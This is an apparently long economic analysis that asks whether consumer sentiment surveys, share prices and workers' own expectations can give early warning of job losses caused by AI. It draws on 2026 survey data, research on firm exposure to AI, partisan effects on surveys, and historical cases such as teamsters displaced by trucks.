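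American consumers may have done something similar in November 2026. AI shares had lost $6 trillion by the middle of the month, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026), yet the Conference Board's index jumped that month. Morningstar's *U.S. Consumer Confidence Came Roaring Back in November, Conference Board Says* (2026) cites a Conference Board economist who attributed the gain to favourable views of the labour market and perhaps to the end of uncertainty over the midterm elections. So far, consumers have been right not to treat the sell-off as a sign of mass unemployment, but they were cheerful about the labour market in a month when employers cut jobs. The sell-off could also have effects that haven't appeared yet.

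### When cheaper labour raises share prices

A rising stock market is a useful signal to households because what is good for profits is usually good for jobs. AI could change that. Suppose a company pays its 1,000 employees $80 million a year and makes a profit of $20 million. AI then does the work of 100 of them for $2 million. The company saves $8 million in pay, so its profit rises by $6 million, or 30%. If investors still value it at the same multiple of profit, its share price also rises by 30%, while a tenth of its jobs disappear. The price would rise as soon as investors foresaw the saving, possibly long before anyone was dismissed. A household that took the rising price as good news would therefore become more hopeful before the job losses.

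This depends on the company keeping the savings. If its competitors buy the same AI and they all cut their prices, customers gain instead of shareholders, and the share price may hardly move.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, found evidence of the pattern around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used a language model to judge which of 19,265 work tasks ChatGPT could help people do more effectively. They used these judgements to calculate each occupation's exposure, then calculated each listed American company's exposure from the occupations of its staff. In the two weeks after the release, the most exposed fifth of companies gained almost 5% in value relative to the least exposed fifth. The result held when they excluded technology companies, whose gains might have come from selling AI.

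Meanwhile, demand for exposed workers fell. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another (a typical-sized gap between occupations) had about 8% fewer job postings and 0.6% lower hourly wages after the release, relative to before. The release was apparently good news for investors but bad news for these workers. However, the postings data end in August 2023, and between the release and then, rising interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies after a hiring boom could also have reduced postings. Eisfeldt and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared occupations within the same company, so it can't be explained by some companies shrinking overall, but it could still be explained by companies having hired too many programmers.

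Share prices and employment have since moved apart across the whole market too. Revelio Labs' *AI Enthusiasm Is Driving a Jobless Stock Market Boom* (2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by about 86% between the start of 2023 and April 2026, while those companies' employment in the United States fell. Job openings used to track share prices closely and no longer do. But much of the boom came from companies such as Nvidia, which sells AI chips and whose value per employee rose from $16 million to over $100 million. Nvidia's investors are mainly betting on sales, so the boom doesn't show that investors were rewarding job cuts.

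The University of Michigan's index fell to 44.8 in May 2026, its lowest ever, according to Trading Economics' *US Consumer Sentiment Falls to Second-Lowest on Record*. Shares were heading for an eighth straight week of gains that month, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street keeps rising, even as U.S. households keep getting more discouraged* (2026). If confidence had kept following share prices, it should have boomed too, and it would have been badly misleading about hiring. The AI boom has clearly not made American households optimistic. It may still have kept the index a little higher than it would otherwise have been, since Van Zandweghe's estimate concerns the effect of share prices on their own, and sentiment can fall for other reasons at the same time.

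### The gap between shareholders and everyone else

The national figure combines households with very different stakes in the stock market. In early November 2025, during a government shutdown, Michigan's index fell from 53.6 to 50.3, while the most heavily invested consumers became more optimistic, as Fortune (2025) reported. Bove (2026), in *Americans making more than $100,000 are quickly losing faith in the economy*, puts the rise in sentiment at 11% for the third with the largest holdings. Trading Economics' *US Consumer Sentiment Near Record Low* reports that by the end of the month this group's sentiment was about two points below October's level, probably because share prices had fallen.

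The rise and fall in large shareholders' confidence could both be chance, so they don't show that this group's mood follows the market within weeks. A third of Michigan's mid-month sample is only about 140 people. Michigan treats a monthly change in its whole sample as significant only if it reaches 4.8 points. For a group this small, the threshold is roughly ten points, and a rise of 11% is probably six or seven points.

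The University of Michigan's *Sentiment stagnates, wealth gaps grow* (2026) reports that in February 2026 sentiment was more than 30% higher among the wealthiest consumers than among people without shares. Sentiment rose that month among the largest shareholders and fell among people without shares. The two changes cancelled out, so the national index moved by only 0.2 points and did not show the growing gap.

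If people still took rising share prices as a signal of better times for everyone, those without shares should have become more confident too. They didn't, which suggests that the wealth effect now matters more than it did in Otoo's data, or that people who don't benefit from the boom no longer believe the signal. Shareholders also tend to have higher incomes and cope better with high prices, which would produce a gap in confidence even if share prices didn't move. The gap can also narrow. *Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in early November 2026, before the worst of the sell-off, sentiment improved for almost everyone except the households with the most shares.

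A rising market can't make people who own no shares feel richer, but their confidence is a limited guide to AI displacement because they are less likely to do the work that AI threatens. Eisfeldt and colleagues estimated that generative AI could help with 40% of the tasks in white-collar jobs but only 9% in blue-collar and service jobs, and that better-paid occupations were more exposed. Many of the people with most to lose from AI at work therefore own shares that AI has made more valuable.

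Such people can be pleased about their savings and worried about their jobs at the same time. Bove reports that between January and November 2025, when the stock market did well, sentiment fell by 32.1% among the top third of earners, slightly more than among the middle and bottom thirds. Michigan's researchers found that by January 2026 the job fears that Fox noticed among graduates were also particularly high among people with higher incomes. A question about the respondent's job measures that worry directly, whereas the headline index mixes it with satisfaction about savings.

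### Share prices as a warning in their own right

If investors can see which companies will need fewer workers, it may be better to watch share prices than to survey households. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that companies and employees could use market prices to see where AI is likely to be most disruptive.

The best evidence for this comes from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), which measures how each company's shares respond to the growing use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Its data on AI use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of world use. The paper compares each company's share returns over 26 weeks with the weekly growth in agent use, after allowing for the movement of the whole market. A company counts as highly exposed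 if its shares do relatively well in weeks when agent use grows fast.

They then counted job postings at 1,784 listed companies. Postings at companies one standard deviation more exposed grew 2.11% less over the following six months and 3.20% less over nine. The average company posted 334 jobs a month, so the six-month effect is about seven fewer postings a month.

A second comparison used exposures measured just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. The release made agents considerably more capable. Until then, job postings had grown no differently at exposed companies than at others. Over the next six months, they grew by 4.73% less for each standard deviation of exposure. The difference was in non-senior jobs, with no clear change for senior ones.

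So share prices contained information about hiring before hiring changed, and they pointed to the junior posts that the unemployment rate can easily miss. No confidence index has produced as good a result for AI. But Borri and colleagues found the pattern afterwards, and nobody issued a warning based on it in September 2025. Their comparison between companies also cannot show whether total hiring fell or moved to less exposed companies.

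A harder problem is that the same job losses can go with a rising or a falling share price:

| Why the share price moves | Share price | Likely effect on the company's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI does employees' work more cheaply | Rises | Fewer |
| AI makes employees more productive and sales grow | Rises | The same or more |
| Customers use AI instead of the company's product | Falls | Fewer |
| A rival releases a better or cheaper AI model | Falls, for AI developers | Unclear |

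The first two cases look identical in the share price. Eisfeldt and colleagues use descriptions of jobs, rather than stock market data, to separate them by whether AI can do an occupation's core tasks or only its supplemental ones. Proofreaders and web developers are exposed mainly through core tasks, and financial managers through supplemental ones. When all of an occupation's exposure came from core tasks, the fall in postings was 66% larger.

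In the third case, the company itself loses out. Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, found that a company's profits and employment both fall when other companies' inventions displace its products or methods. Borri and colleagues mention research by Green, Li and Papanikolaou that found a similar threat from AI. Companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally did worse than others on the stock market around the launch of plugins for Cowork, an AI agent. A warning system that reacted only when exposed companies' shares rose would miss job losses at these companies.

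AI shares also move for reasons that have little to do with employment. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that futures linked to OpenAI fell by 5.0% when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, and that shares in the listed Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell much further than those of Alphabet or Meta. Investors were reassessing who would profit from AI, not how many people it would replace. After the sell-off of November 2026, an investment firm told Institutional Investor that expectations had simply been too high (*The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*).

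Turning share prices into a list of threatened occupations is harder still. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, calculated each occupation's exposure from the share prices of the companies that employ it. Existing scores of what AI can do explain less than 2% of the differences between occupations on this measure. Investors may know something that the scores leave out, but a share price reflects everything that affects a company's profits, and it is the same for every occupation there, so a typist and a sales manager at one insurer would get the same warning.

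Share prices would give many workers no warning, because private companies, charities and public bodies do not have them. The listed companies in the job-postings study account for about 18% of American postings in its data. A survey can still include people who work for unlisted employers.

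## How politics, prices and news move confidence without any change in jobs

In September 2026 the Conference Board's Consumer Confidence Index fell to its lowest level since April 2014, lower even than during the pandemic. By November it had gained more than 21 points. *US consumer confidence soars with elections in the rearview mirror* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that respondents had also become more optimistic about the number of jobs available, and the labour differential rose by 7.6 points that month to 12.4. Ten days later, the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000.

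| 2026 | Conference Board index | Michigan index | Jobs added, earlier estimate | Jobs added, December estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 81.9 | 48.1 | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| October | 91.9 | 48.0 | 165,000 | 144,000 |
| November | 103.3 | 51.5 | – | −6,000 |

The revised figures in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, show that hiring had almost stopped in September, when confidence was lowest. The government's first estimate didn't show this, so households may have noticed the slowdown before the statisticians did. But Michigan's index barely moved in October, when hiring recovered, and both indices rose in November, when hiring stalled again. Hiring was far worse in February, when employers cut 156,000 jobs, yet Michigan's index was about 57, higher than in any month in the table.

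One month's payroll figure is weak evidence too. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics called employment "essentially unchanged" in November. A revision as large as September's could turn the loss of 6,000 into a gain of 50,000. Unemployment also fell slightly, so people who said jobs were plentiful were not clearly wrong. If confidence leads employment by 6 to 18 months, as Blanchflower and Bryson argue, nobody can judge November's optimism until well into 2027. Still, November shows that the index can jump by 11 points without hiring picking up at the same time.

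### The midterms, petrol and a good jobs report

Shortly before or during the November survey, the Democrats won the midterm elections, the average price of petrol fell from $4.30 to $3.61 a gallon within a month, and the government published an unexpectedly good jobs report for October. The jobs report may explain why people thought jobs were easier to find. If so, their November answers partly reflected October hiring figures that were already public.

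The breakdown by party points to the election. Confidence rose sharply among Democrats and independents and fell modestly among Republicans. In Econbrowser's *November Confidence Boost Interpreted* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn attributes the jump arithmetically to the expectations of Democrats and independents. Petrol prices and jobs reports reach supporters of both parties, so they are unlikely to explain why the parties moved in opposite directions.

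That doesn't show how much of the total gain was political. Suppose cheaper petrol raised everyone's confidence by six points, while the election raised Democrats' confidence by ten and lowered Republicans' by eight. Republicans' confidence would fall by two points, even though cheaper petrol accounted for a good part of the national rise. Also, almost half of the recovery since September came in October, before the election.

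Chinn found a much smaller partisan split in the Michigan survey, whose index rose only 3.5 points in November. The preliminary December reading, the first collected entirely after the election, was 55.7. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) shows Republicans' expectations again moving in the opposite direction from everyone else's.

September's fall is harder to attribute to politics. Democrats and Republicans in the Michigan survey both became much gloomier as fuel prices and trade tensions rose, according to Xinhua's *U.S. consumer sentiment takes a hit in September* (2026). Zapler (2026) reported in *Republicans sour on the economy* that Republicans' confidence had already plummeted under a president of their own party.

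### How far politics moves the answers

People are more confident when their party holds the White House. In May 2026, under a Republican president, Michigan's index was 84.6 among Republicans, 40.6 among independents and 32.8 among Democrats. In June 2022, under a Democratic president, it was 66.4 among Democrats and 33.0 among Republicans. These figures come from *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* (Hsu, 2026), a report by the survey's director.

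Opposite swings in confidence among Democrats and Republicans partly cancel out in the national index. Hsu shows that the national index closely follows the index for independents alone, and concludes that neither party's supporters dominate it. This is reassuring only if independents are neutral, and in November 2026 they moved with the Democrats.

The index also depends on each party's share of the sample. Since March 2025 the share of Michigan's respondents who call themselves Republicans has fallen below its earlier range of roughly 21% to 31%. Given the party gap in May 2026, replacing Republicans with Democrats in 5% of the sample would lower the index by 2.6 points even if nobody's opinion had changed. Hsu attributes the fall in the Republican share to a shift in the country itself, which Gallup's polls also suggest. About one in five people whom Michigan interviews again name a different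 affiliation from before, which makes the party averages hard to interpret too. The averages for Republicans and independents can both rise if a Republican whose confidence is between the two averages starts to identify as an independent.

Politics affects people's answers about their own jobs much less. Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, studied 12 presidential elections using the Michigan and New York Fed surveys. The New York Fed survey doesn't ask about party, so they predicted it from characteristics such as age, education and state. They compared how the winner's and loser's supporters changed their answers after each election.

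After the 2016 election, the winning side's estimate of the chance of higher national unemployment fell by 7.4 percentage points relative to the losing side's. The fall was 7.7 points after 2020 and 11.2 after 2024. People's estimates of their chance of losing their own job hardly moved, and only the 2024 change was even weakly significant.

When Koh and colleagues tested their method of predicting party on Michigan respondents who had stated an affiliation, it was right only 56.7% of the time. Wrong labels make the two sides look more alike than they are, so the true swings are probably larger, and they could have missed a small partisan effect on job-loss answers.

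Politics has little effect on people's answers about losing their own job, but it does affect their answers about family finances. After the 2026 midterms, the polling company Morning Consult found that Democrats' expectations for their own finances rose by 12 points and Republicans' fell by 6, according to International Business Times' *Republicans Are More Pessimistic About The Economic Future After The Midterms* (2026). Koh and colleagues' results suggest that expected inflation is one reason. After elections, expected pay in dollars did not switch along party lines, but expected income after inflation did, because the winning side expected prices to rise more slowly.

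### From telephone to web

Michigan's move to web interviews in 2024 lowered its readings somewhat. The survey had run experimental web interviews alongside the official telephone ones since 2017, so Hsu could compare the two. In June 2022 the index was 50.0 by telephone and 46.3 on the web. The two series rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.97.

A 3.7-point gap is too small to explain why sentiment has been so low. The May 2026 reading of 44.8 is a record low even compared with the earlier web interviews. Chinn applies an outside adjustment for the change and still finds sentiment fairly low.

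The web sample is probably more representative than the mobile-phone sample it replaced. In mobile-phone interviews, the share of respondents from reliably Democratic counties exceeded the share from reliably Republican counties by 22 percentage points on average, when the true difference was 8 to 10 points. In the web survey, the gap is under 10 points. Comparisons of 2026 with 2019 therefore use samples of different quality.

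### Prices and the tone of the news

Both of Michigan's recent record lows came when prices were rising fast and unemployment was low. In June 2022 inflation was at its highest in decades. By September 2026, after the war with Iran pushed up fuel prices, sentiment was 16% below February's level, and people expected 4.6% inflation over the next year, up from 3.4%.

In November, expected inflation fell from 4.7% to 3.7% as the index rose, according to Xinhua's *Потребительские настроения в США улучшились после промежуточных выборов в Конгресс* (2026), a Russian-language report on the survey. Most respondents still thought inflation would cause them more hardship than unemployment over the next year or two. Because the election happened at the same time, these figures don't show how much of the rise in confidence was due to lower expected inflation.

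Prices can also move the two halves of an index in opposite directions. In early October, Michigan's measure of current conditions dropped by 12.2% while its Expectations Index rose by 2.2%. Hsu (2026) reports in *Preliminary Results for October 2026* that people thought it a much worse time to buy large household goods because of high prices and borrowing costs. Someone looking for job losses would do better to ignore the question about buying these goods, but it makes up a fifth of Michigan's headline index.

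The effect of the tone of economic news is harder to isolate, because journalists report more bad news when the economy is doing badly. If confidence falls after a month of gloomy headlines, the cause could be the headlines or the events behind them. To separate the two, a researcher needs bad news that has nothing to do with the economy.

### Mass shootings as a test

Lagerborg, Pappa and Ravn (2021), in *Sentimental Business Cycles*, used mass shootings as this kind of news. Mass shootings receive heavy coverage and distress people far from the scene, but they do not destroy factories or change interest rates. The economists counted deaths in the 42 public shootings that killed at least seven people between 1965 and 2018, excluding gang crime and robberies. Their main estimates use only the months up to August 2007, which excludes the financial crisis and the later years when shootings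 became frequent.

Lagerborg and colleagues first predicted Michigan's Expectations Index, unemployment, industrial production, share prices and several other series from their recent values. They treated each month's prediction error as a surprise. Some surprises in confidence reflect real economic news, so they used the deaths to isolate a part that does not. If confidence tends to fall unexpectedly in months with many deaths, that part of the fall is a change of mood. They could then trace its effects on the other series.

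Confidence stayed lower for 12 to 15 months after such a shock. Industrial production fell, households bought less and employers advertised fewer vacancies. Unemployment rose and stayed significantly higher for more than a year. Pappa's *Mass shootings, sentiment, and the business cycle* puts this at around two years. Lagerborg and colleagues estimate that changes in mood from all causes, not just shootings, explain about 20% of the unpredictable movement in unemployment 3 to 16 months ahead.

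The method only works if shootings affect the economy solely through confidence. But people might avoid shopping centres for a while after an attack, which would reduce sales even if they were as hopeful about the economy as before. Lagerborg and colleagues found that expectations fell more among people living in the county of a shooting than among people elsewhere. This supports the claim that shootings lower confidence, but it can't rule out other effects on spending.

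The evidence is also thin. Judging by the reported frequencies, only about 22 of the shootings fall within the period used for the main estimates. The Michigan survey was not monthly until 1977, so the earlier monthly values are interpolated. Other economists, including Barsky and Sims, have found that changes in mood have only small, temporary effects on the economy.

### Pessimism that brings about job losses

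Lagerborg and colleagues explain their result with a model in which the economy can end up with high unemployment simply because enough people came to expect it. When worried households save more, companies sell less and post fewer vacancies. Anyone who loses a job then takes longer to find another, which makes unemployment more costly and gives everyone more reason to save.

A fall in confidence of this kind would improve forecasts of unemployment. It would probably improve even forecasts that already include share prices, because share prices did not react significantly to the mood shocks. But no employer had automated anything, so even predicting unemployment perfectly would not show that an index can detect job losses caused by AI.

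The right government response depends on why jobs were lost. If people cut their spending out of fear, lower interest rates or tax cuts could restore the lost jobs, but these measures would do much less for a translator whose clients now use AI.

This effect may be weaker today than before 2007. Americans spent at a solid pace through 2026 although surveys were gloomy. Hector Sandoval, an economist at the University of Florida, told Marketplace (2025) that sentiment was a good predictor of spending before the pandemic but has since become noisier, partly because of politics. Koh and colleagues found no clear difference in how Democrats' and Republicans' spending changed around the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though the two groups' views of the economy reversed. They argue that people base spending on their own prospects, not the country's. If that is right, any part of November's jump in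 confidence that came from the election will create few jobs, and widespread fear of losing one's own job would threaten employment more than pessimism about the country.

### Comparing workers within the same month

One way to reduce this noise is to compare groups of workers instead of tracking national confidence. An election or a fall in petrol prices reaches programmers and plumbers in the same month. Suppose programmers' average estimate of their chance of losing their job rises from 16% to 22%, while plumbers' rises from 12% to 16%. If a nationwide scare added four percentage points to both, subtracting the plumbers' increase from the programmers' removes its effect and leaves two points, which could reflect something specific to programming.

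The subtraction fails when the same event affects the groups differently, and there are several ways this could happen:

- **Politics.** If 60% of one occupation and 40% of another support the winning party, a swing like that of 2024 would open a gap of 2.2 points between their average estimates of the chance of higher national unemployment. Asking about the respondent's own job should avoid most of this.
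- **Prices and wealth.** In early October 2026 sentiment dropped steeply among people with lower incomes or small shareholdings. In November the Conference Board's biggest gains were among its youngest adults and people with higher incomes, as Morningstar reports. Age and income also vary between occupations with high and low AI exposure.
- **Sensitivity.** Du and colleagues found that graduates' estimates of their chance of losing a job react about twice as strongly as those of people with no more than a high-school education. A scare that adds three points for plumbers might add six for programmers, even if both jobs are equally safe.
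- **Interview method.** In June 2022 independents' sentiment was 7.8 points lower on the web than by telephone, but Republicans' was only 1.7 points lower. The web samples were small, so part of that difference may be chance. It would matter only for comparisons that span the 2024 switch.

News about AI is a special case because it concerns the same occupations that an analyst would compare with the rest. Falling sales can also hurt some industries more than others, since people put off buying cars sooner than food. If the industries that lose sales happen to employ many people in AI-exposed work, those workers would be right to fear for their jobs, but AI would not be the cause.

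Comparing groups also removes some of what the survey is meant to detect. If AI reduced hiring by the same amount in every occupation, the difference between groups would not show it.

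## Whether workers foresee their own job loss

Comparing occupations works only if people's answers are informative about their own jobs. Economists have checked this with panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly. If a worker puts the chance of losing her job at 30%, researchers can see a year or two later whether she lost it.

### Stated chances and actual job losses

Much of the American evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of people over 50 and their spouses. *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior* (Stephens, 2003) was the first paper to show that workers' answers to the survey predict who later loses a job.

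In *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, Hendren (2017) examined 26,640 estimates that employees under 65 gave between 1992 and 2013 of their chance of losing their job within twelve months. The average estimate was 15.7%, but only 3.1% of the employees lost a job involuntarily in that time. Among those who answered zero, 1.9% did.

The answers were about five times too high on average, but workers who gave higher answers were more likely to lose their jobs. Hendren compared workers of similar age, pay, occupation, industry and length of service, and found that each extra percentage point in the answer went with about 0.08 percentage points more actual risk. A worker who answered 60% was about four percentage points more likely to lose the job than a similar worker who answered 10%, which is a large difference when the average risk is 3.1%.

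Hendren mainly wanted to explain why hardly anyone sells private insurance against job loss. His explanation is that the people most likely to buy it know they are likely to need it. A company called PayCheck Guardian sold such policies from 2008 to 2009. Industry consultants said its customers probably knew their own situation better than an insurer could.

*Fears and realisations of employment insecurity* (Dickerson and Green, 2009) ran a similar check on workers of all ages in Germany and Australia. It used 43,207 German answers about the next two years and 34,622 Australian answers about the next twelve months. Workers again overestimated the danger, this time by a factor of about two. Germans put their chance of losing their job at 21.4% on average, and 9.7% lost it. Australians put theirs at 10.1%, and 4.9% lost their jobs.

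| Stated chance of losing the job | Germany: lost it within two years | Australia: lost it within one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 12.0% |
| 80% | 24.1% | 15.6% |
| 100% | 42.2% | 35.9% |

(The Australian figures cover a band of answers around each number, such as 45% to 54%.)

Workers' actual risk of losing their job mostly rises with the chance they state, but many workers err in each direction. More than half of the Germans who were certain they would lose their job did not lose it within two years. About 42% of German respondents put their chance at zero, but 5.9% of this group lost their jobs anyway, making up about a quarter of all job losers.

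Dickerson and Green considered whether the overestimates arose because workers lost their jobs later than they had expected, or because they quit before their employer could dismiss them. The evidence for both explanations was weak. In Australia, only another 1.9% lost their jobs in the second year, and people who had given high probabilities were no more likely to be among them. People who gave high probabilities were also only slightly more likely to quit.

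British workers have some foresight too. In *Job Insecurity and Wages*, Campbell, Carruth and colleagues (2007) found that fear of unemployment predicted later unemployment, even after they controlled for observable, objective risk factors. People were more afraid if they or a close friend had been unemployed before.

### Ranking people and measuring change

These studies show that workers' answers rank them by risk fairly well, since those who give higher probabilities lose their jobs more often. But the answers are poorly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, about 30% of the workers who answer 30% would lose their jobs. An index that tracks change over time doesn't need calibrated answers, but it needs more than a correct ranking of workers.

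Suppose a survey covers 100 claims handlers and 100 nurses in two successive years:

| | Average answer, year 1 | Jobs lost, year 1 | Average answer, year 2 | Jobs lost, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers | 30% | 6 | 40% | 6 |
| Nurses | 10% | 2 | 20% | 2 |

The ranking is right in both years, but the overall average has risen from 20% to 30% while job losses have stayed the same, so an index built on these answers would give a false alarm. Suppose instead that the second year's answers were 60% and 20%, and that 12 claims handlers and 4 nurses lost their jobs. The answers would still be five times too high, but the index would have doubled when job losses doubled. An index therefore needs people to be wrong by about the same factor every year.

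The panel studies provide only part of this evidence. When Hendren compared people with themselves in other years, each extra point in the answer still went with about 0.07 points more risk, so the answers reflect changes in a worker's own risk as well as lasting differences between workers. But Hendren also removed any change common to all workers in a given year, such as a general rise in fear, which is what a national index would record. Du and colleagues tested this more directly using national averages, and found that people's fears for their own jobs followed actual job losses only loosely.

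Comparing occupations within the same month has better support, since it relies on differences between workers, but the signal would be small. If programmers' average answer rose by two points more than plumbers', Hendren's figure of 0.08 would imply one extra job loss for every 600 programmers. That estimate is probably too low, because individual answers contain a lot of noise, some of which cancels out when researchers average over many people. In the Australian survey, for example, 305 answers gave a 100% chance both of losing the job and of leaving it voluntarily within the year. These studies don't show how much higher the estimate should be for a whole occupation.

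### How much notice workers have

Hendren estimates that workers get about 80% of the information about a job loss in the last year before it happens, counting the dismissal itself, and about 10% in the year before that. The 80% estimate implies that when people were asked their chance of losing their job within a year, those who then lost it gave answers averaging only about 20 percentage points higher than those who kept it. Perfect foresight would have produced a gap of 100 points.

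Some households act on what they know. Spouses of workers who put their chance of losing their job above 50% were about two percentage points more likely to have recently started work than spouses of workers who put it at zero, a sizeable difference given that only 3.9% of all spouses had done so. In another American survey, Hendren found that households cut spending on food by 2.7% one to two years before the main earner became unemployed, while that person was still in work and income had not started to fall.

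So a few people foresee a job loss more than a year ahead, but most of the warning comes later. The warning may not help them much. Stephens found little evidence that households that had expected a job loss cut their spending less than others when it came, as they should have if they had prepared.

### Finding another job

If AI reduces hiring before it causes layoffs, people's expectations of finding work matter more than their fear of losing it. *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, 2020) compares these expectations with outcomes for 948 unemployed job seekers in the New York Fed's survey between December 2012 and June 2019. Respondents estimated their chance of finding work within three months. Of those who gave the lowest estimates, 18% found work in that time, compared with 72% of those who gave the highest.

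Each extra percentage point in respondents' stated chance of finding a job was associated with a 0.59-point increase in actual job finding, about seven times Hendren's figure for job loss. Part of the difference arises because job loss is rare, so real differences in risk between most workers are small and noise in their answers easily hides them. Still, a survey meant to detect a change in the labour market would get more information from each answer about finding work than from each answer about losing it.

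These answers were eight points too high on average. People who had just become unemployed judged their chances about right, and most of the excess came from the long-term unemployed. Mueller and colleagues followed the same people from month to month and found that their answers did not fall as the search went on. In a separate survey of unemployed people in New Jersey, the answers rose by about two points a month.

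People who don't lower their expectations after months of failed applications may also be slow to notice that employers have stopped hiring, which is a bad sign for early warning. But they may be partly right not to lower them. Mueller and colleagues estimate that the long-term unemployed struggle to find work mostly because their chances were poor from the start, and only a little because each person's chances fall as unemployment continues. The estimate has a wide margin of error.

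Surveys also ask people who still have jobs how easily they could replace them. Dickerson and Green checked these answers for people who later lost their jobs. In Australia, these workers had put their chance of finding an equally good job at 67% on average, but a year later only 48% had a job that paid at least 90% of their old wage. Here too, more confident workers did better, with 54% of those who answered in the top fifth of the scale finding such a job, compared with 30% of those in the bottom fifth.

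Workers thus tend to exaggerate the risk of losing their job and underestimate how hard it would be to find another. None of this evidence covers people looking for their first job. The New York Fed interviews household heads, so its survey misses many school leavers and graduates who live with their parents.

### From horses to driverless cars

The panel studies cover job losses of every kind, so they can't show whether workers foresee the effects of a new technology. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) provides some historical evidence on this. It studies American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, around the time motor trucks replaced them.

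In 1910 the United States had about 10,000 registered trucks and 421,983 teamsters. By 1920 it had just over a million trucks but still had 350,657 teamsters. The number of teamsters then fell by about half, to 177,815 in 1930.

Cavounidis and colleagues start from the idea that an occupation threatened by new technology is riskier for a 20-year-old to enter than for a 60-year-old. The younger worker would spend years learning skills that might soon be worthless, while the older one will probably retire first. As young people stay away, employers have to pay more to attract anyone, and the extra pay (the "obsolescence rent" of the paper's title) draws in older workers. The occupation's workforce should therefore shrink and grow older while wages rise, and wages should fall only when the new technology arrives.

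The economists linked individual men's census records across decades. They found that men who were 20 in 1910 became teamsters by 1920 at only about 66% of the previous decade's rate. Young men who already drove teams were also less likely to stay, while the oldest men became more likely to join. A decline in the trade alone might explain older teamsters staying, but it does not easily explain older men joining from other occupations. Wages also rose before the collapse and then fell sharply.

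Young men may have stayed away for other reasons. The number of chauffeurs rose from 46,000 to 285,000 in the same decade, so some may have been attracted to motor vehicles rather than worried about jobs with horses. The timing is also unclear, because the census took place only every ten years. Newspapers remained doubtful about trucks until the end of the First World War. Either young men saw the potential of trucks before the newspapers did, or many chose their work late in the decade, after the army had shown what trucks could do.

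Cavounidis and colleagues found a similar pattern in recent data, using Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. In the years up to 2019, occupations with higher estimated risk had slower employment growth and faster wage growth, and the average age of their workers rose faster.

*End of the Road* (Salman, 2025) studied how truck drivers responded to self-driving cars. Waymo began offering driverless taxi rides in parts of Phoenix in 2017 and later expanded to San Francisco and other cities. In the Californian postcodes where the taxis ran, the share of licence holders with a commercial licence fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage points relative to other postcodes in the same county.

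Waymo may have chosen neighbourhoods that truck drivers were leaving anyway, so Salman also looked at New York State, where the taxis did not operate. Salman used Facebook data on how many friends people in each postcode had in the places with driverless taxis. In postcodes where these friendships were one standard deviation more common, the share of people with a commercial licence was 9% lower than it would otherwise have been. The effect was larger among young drivers. Salman found no effect among bus and local delivery drivers, whose work is harder to automate, or when using friendships in cities without the taxis instead.

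These drivers reacted before driverless trucks had replaced many people, but their reaction was not necessarily correct. An official American report in 2017 predicted that self-driving vehicles would be widespread by now, and a driver who left the trade because of that prediction may have given up several years of good pay. Drivers who leave may also help bring about the automation they fear, because wages rise when fewer people are willing to drive trucks, and higher wages give companies more reason to automate.

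### Staying away or shut out

Salman suggests that young people may also be avoiding occupations exposed to AI, and that this could explain part of the recent fall in their employment there. But employment would fall and the workforce would age in the same way if employers had stopped hiring juniors. Wages help distinguish the two explanations, because pay should rise if workers are staying away and fall if employers want fewer of them. Eisfeldt and colleagues found slightly lower wages and fewer job postings in exposed occupations, which suggests that employers wanted fewer workers.

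A fall in the number of young people entering a trade is still worth watching as a sign of what workers believe. It is a better sign than a survey answer in one respect, because choosing another career is a bigger commitment than answering a question. But young people could avoid a trade because of a mistaken fear.

The most direct test would be to ask people whether they expect to lose their job to automation, then follow them to see who does. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have mostly measured what workers who fear losing their job plan to do. Golin and Rauh found that Americans who feared losing their job to robots or AI were more likely to intend to retrain or change occupation. The University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* describes a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, in which those who felt at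 greater risk from technology were also more willing to retrain.

Such plans would complicate the test. If a translator foresees that AI will take her work and becomes a teacher in time, she never loses a job involuntarily, and her accurate prediction looks like a false alarm. Golin and Rauh's results suggest that a survey alone would not create many such cases. Telling workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs did not change their plans to retrain or move.

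### What managers know first

Managers decide whether to automate, and they may not tell anyone until the dismissals begin. A worker can notice that orders are down and overtime has stopped without knowing that the finance director has bought software to replace the department. If AI displacement usually happens this way, the foresight found in the panel studies could come entirely from workers at struggling companies, and would then be of little use for detecting job losses caused by AI.

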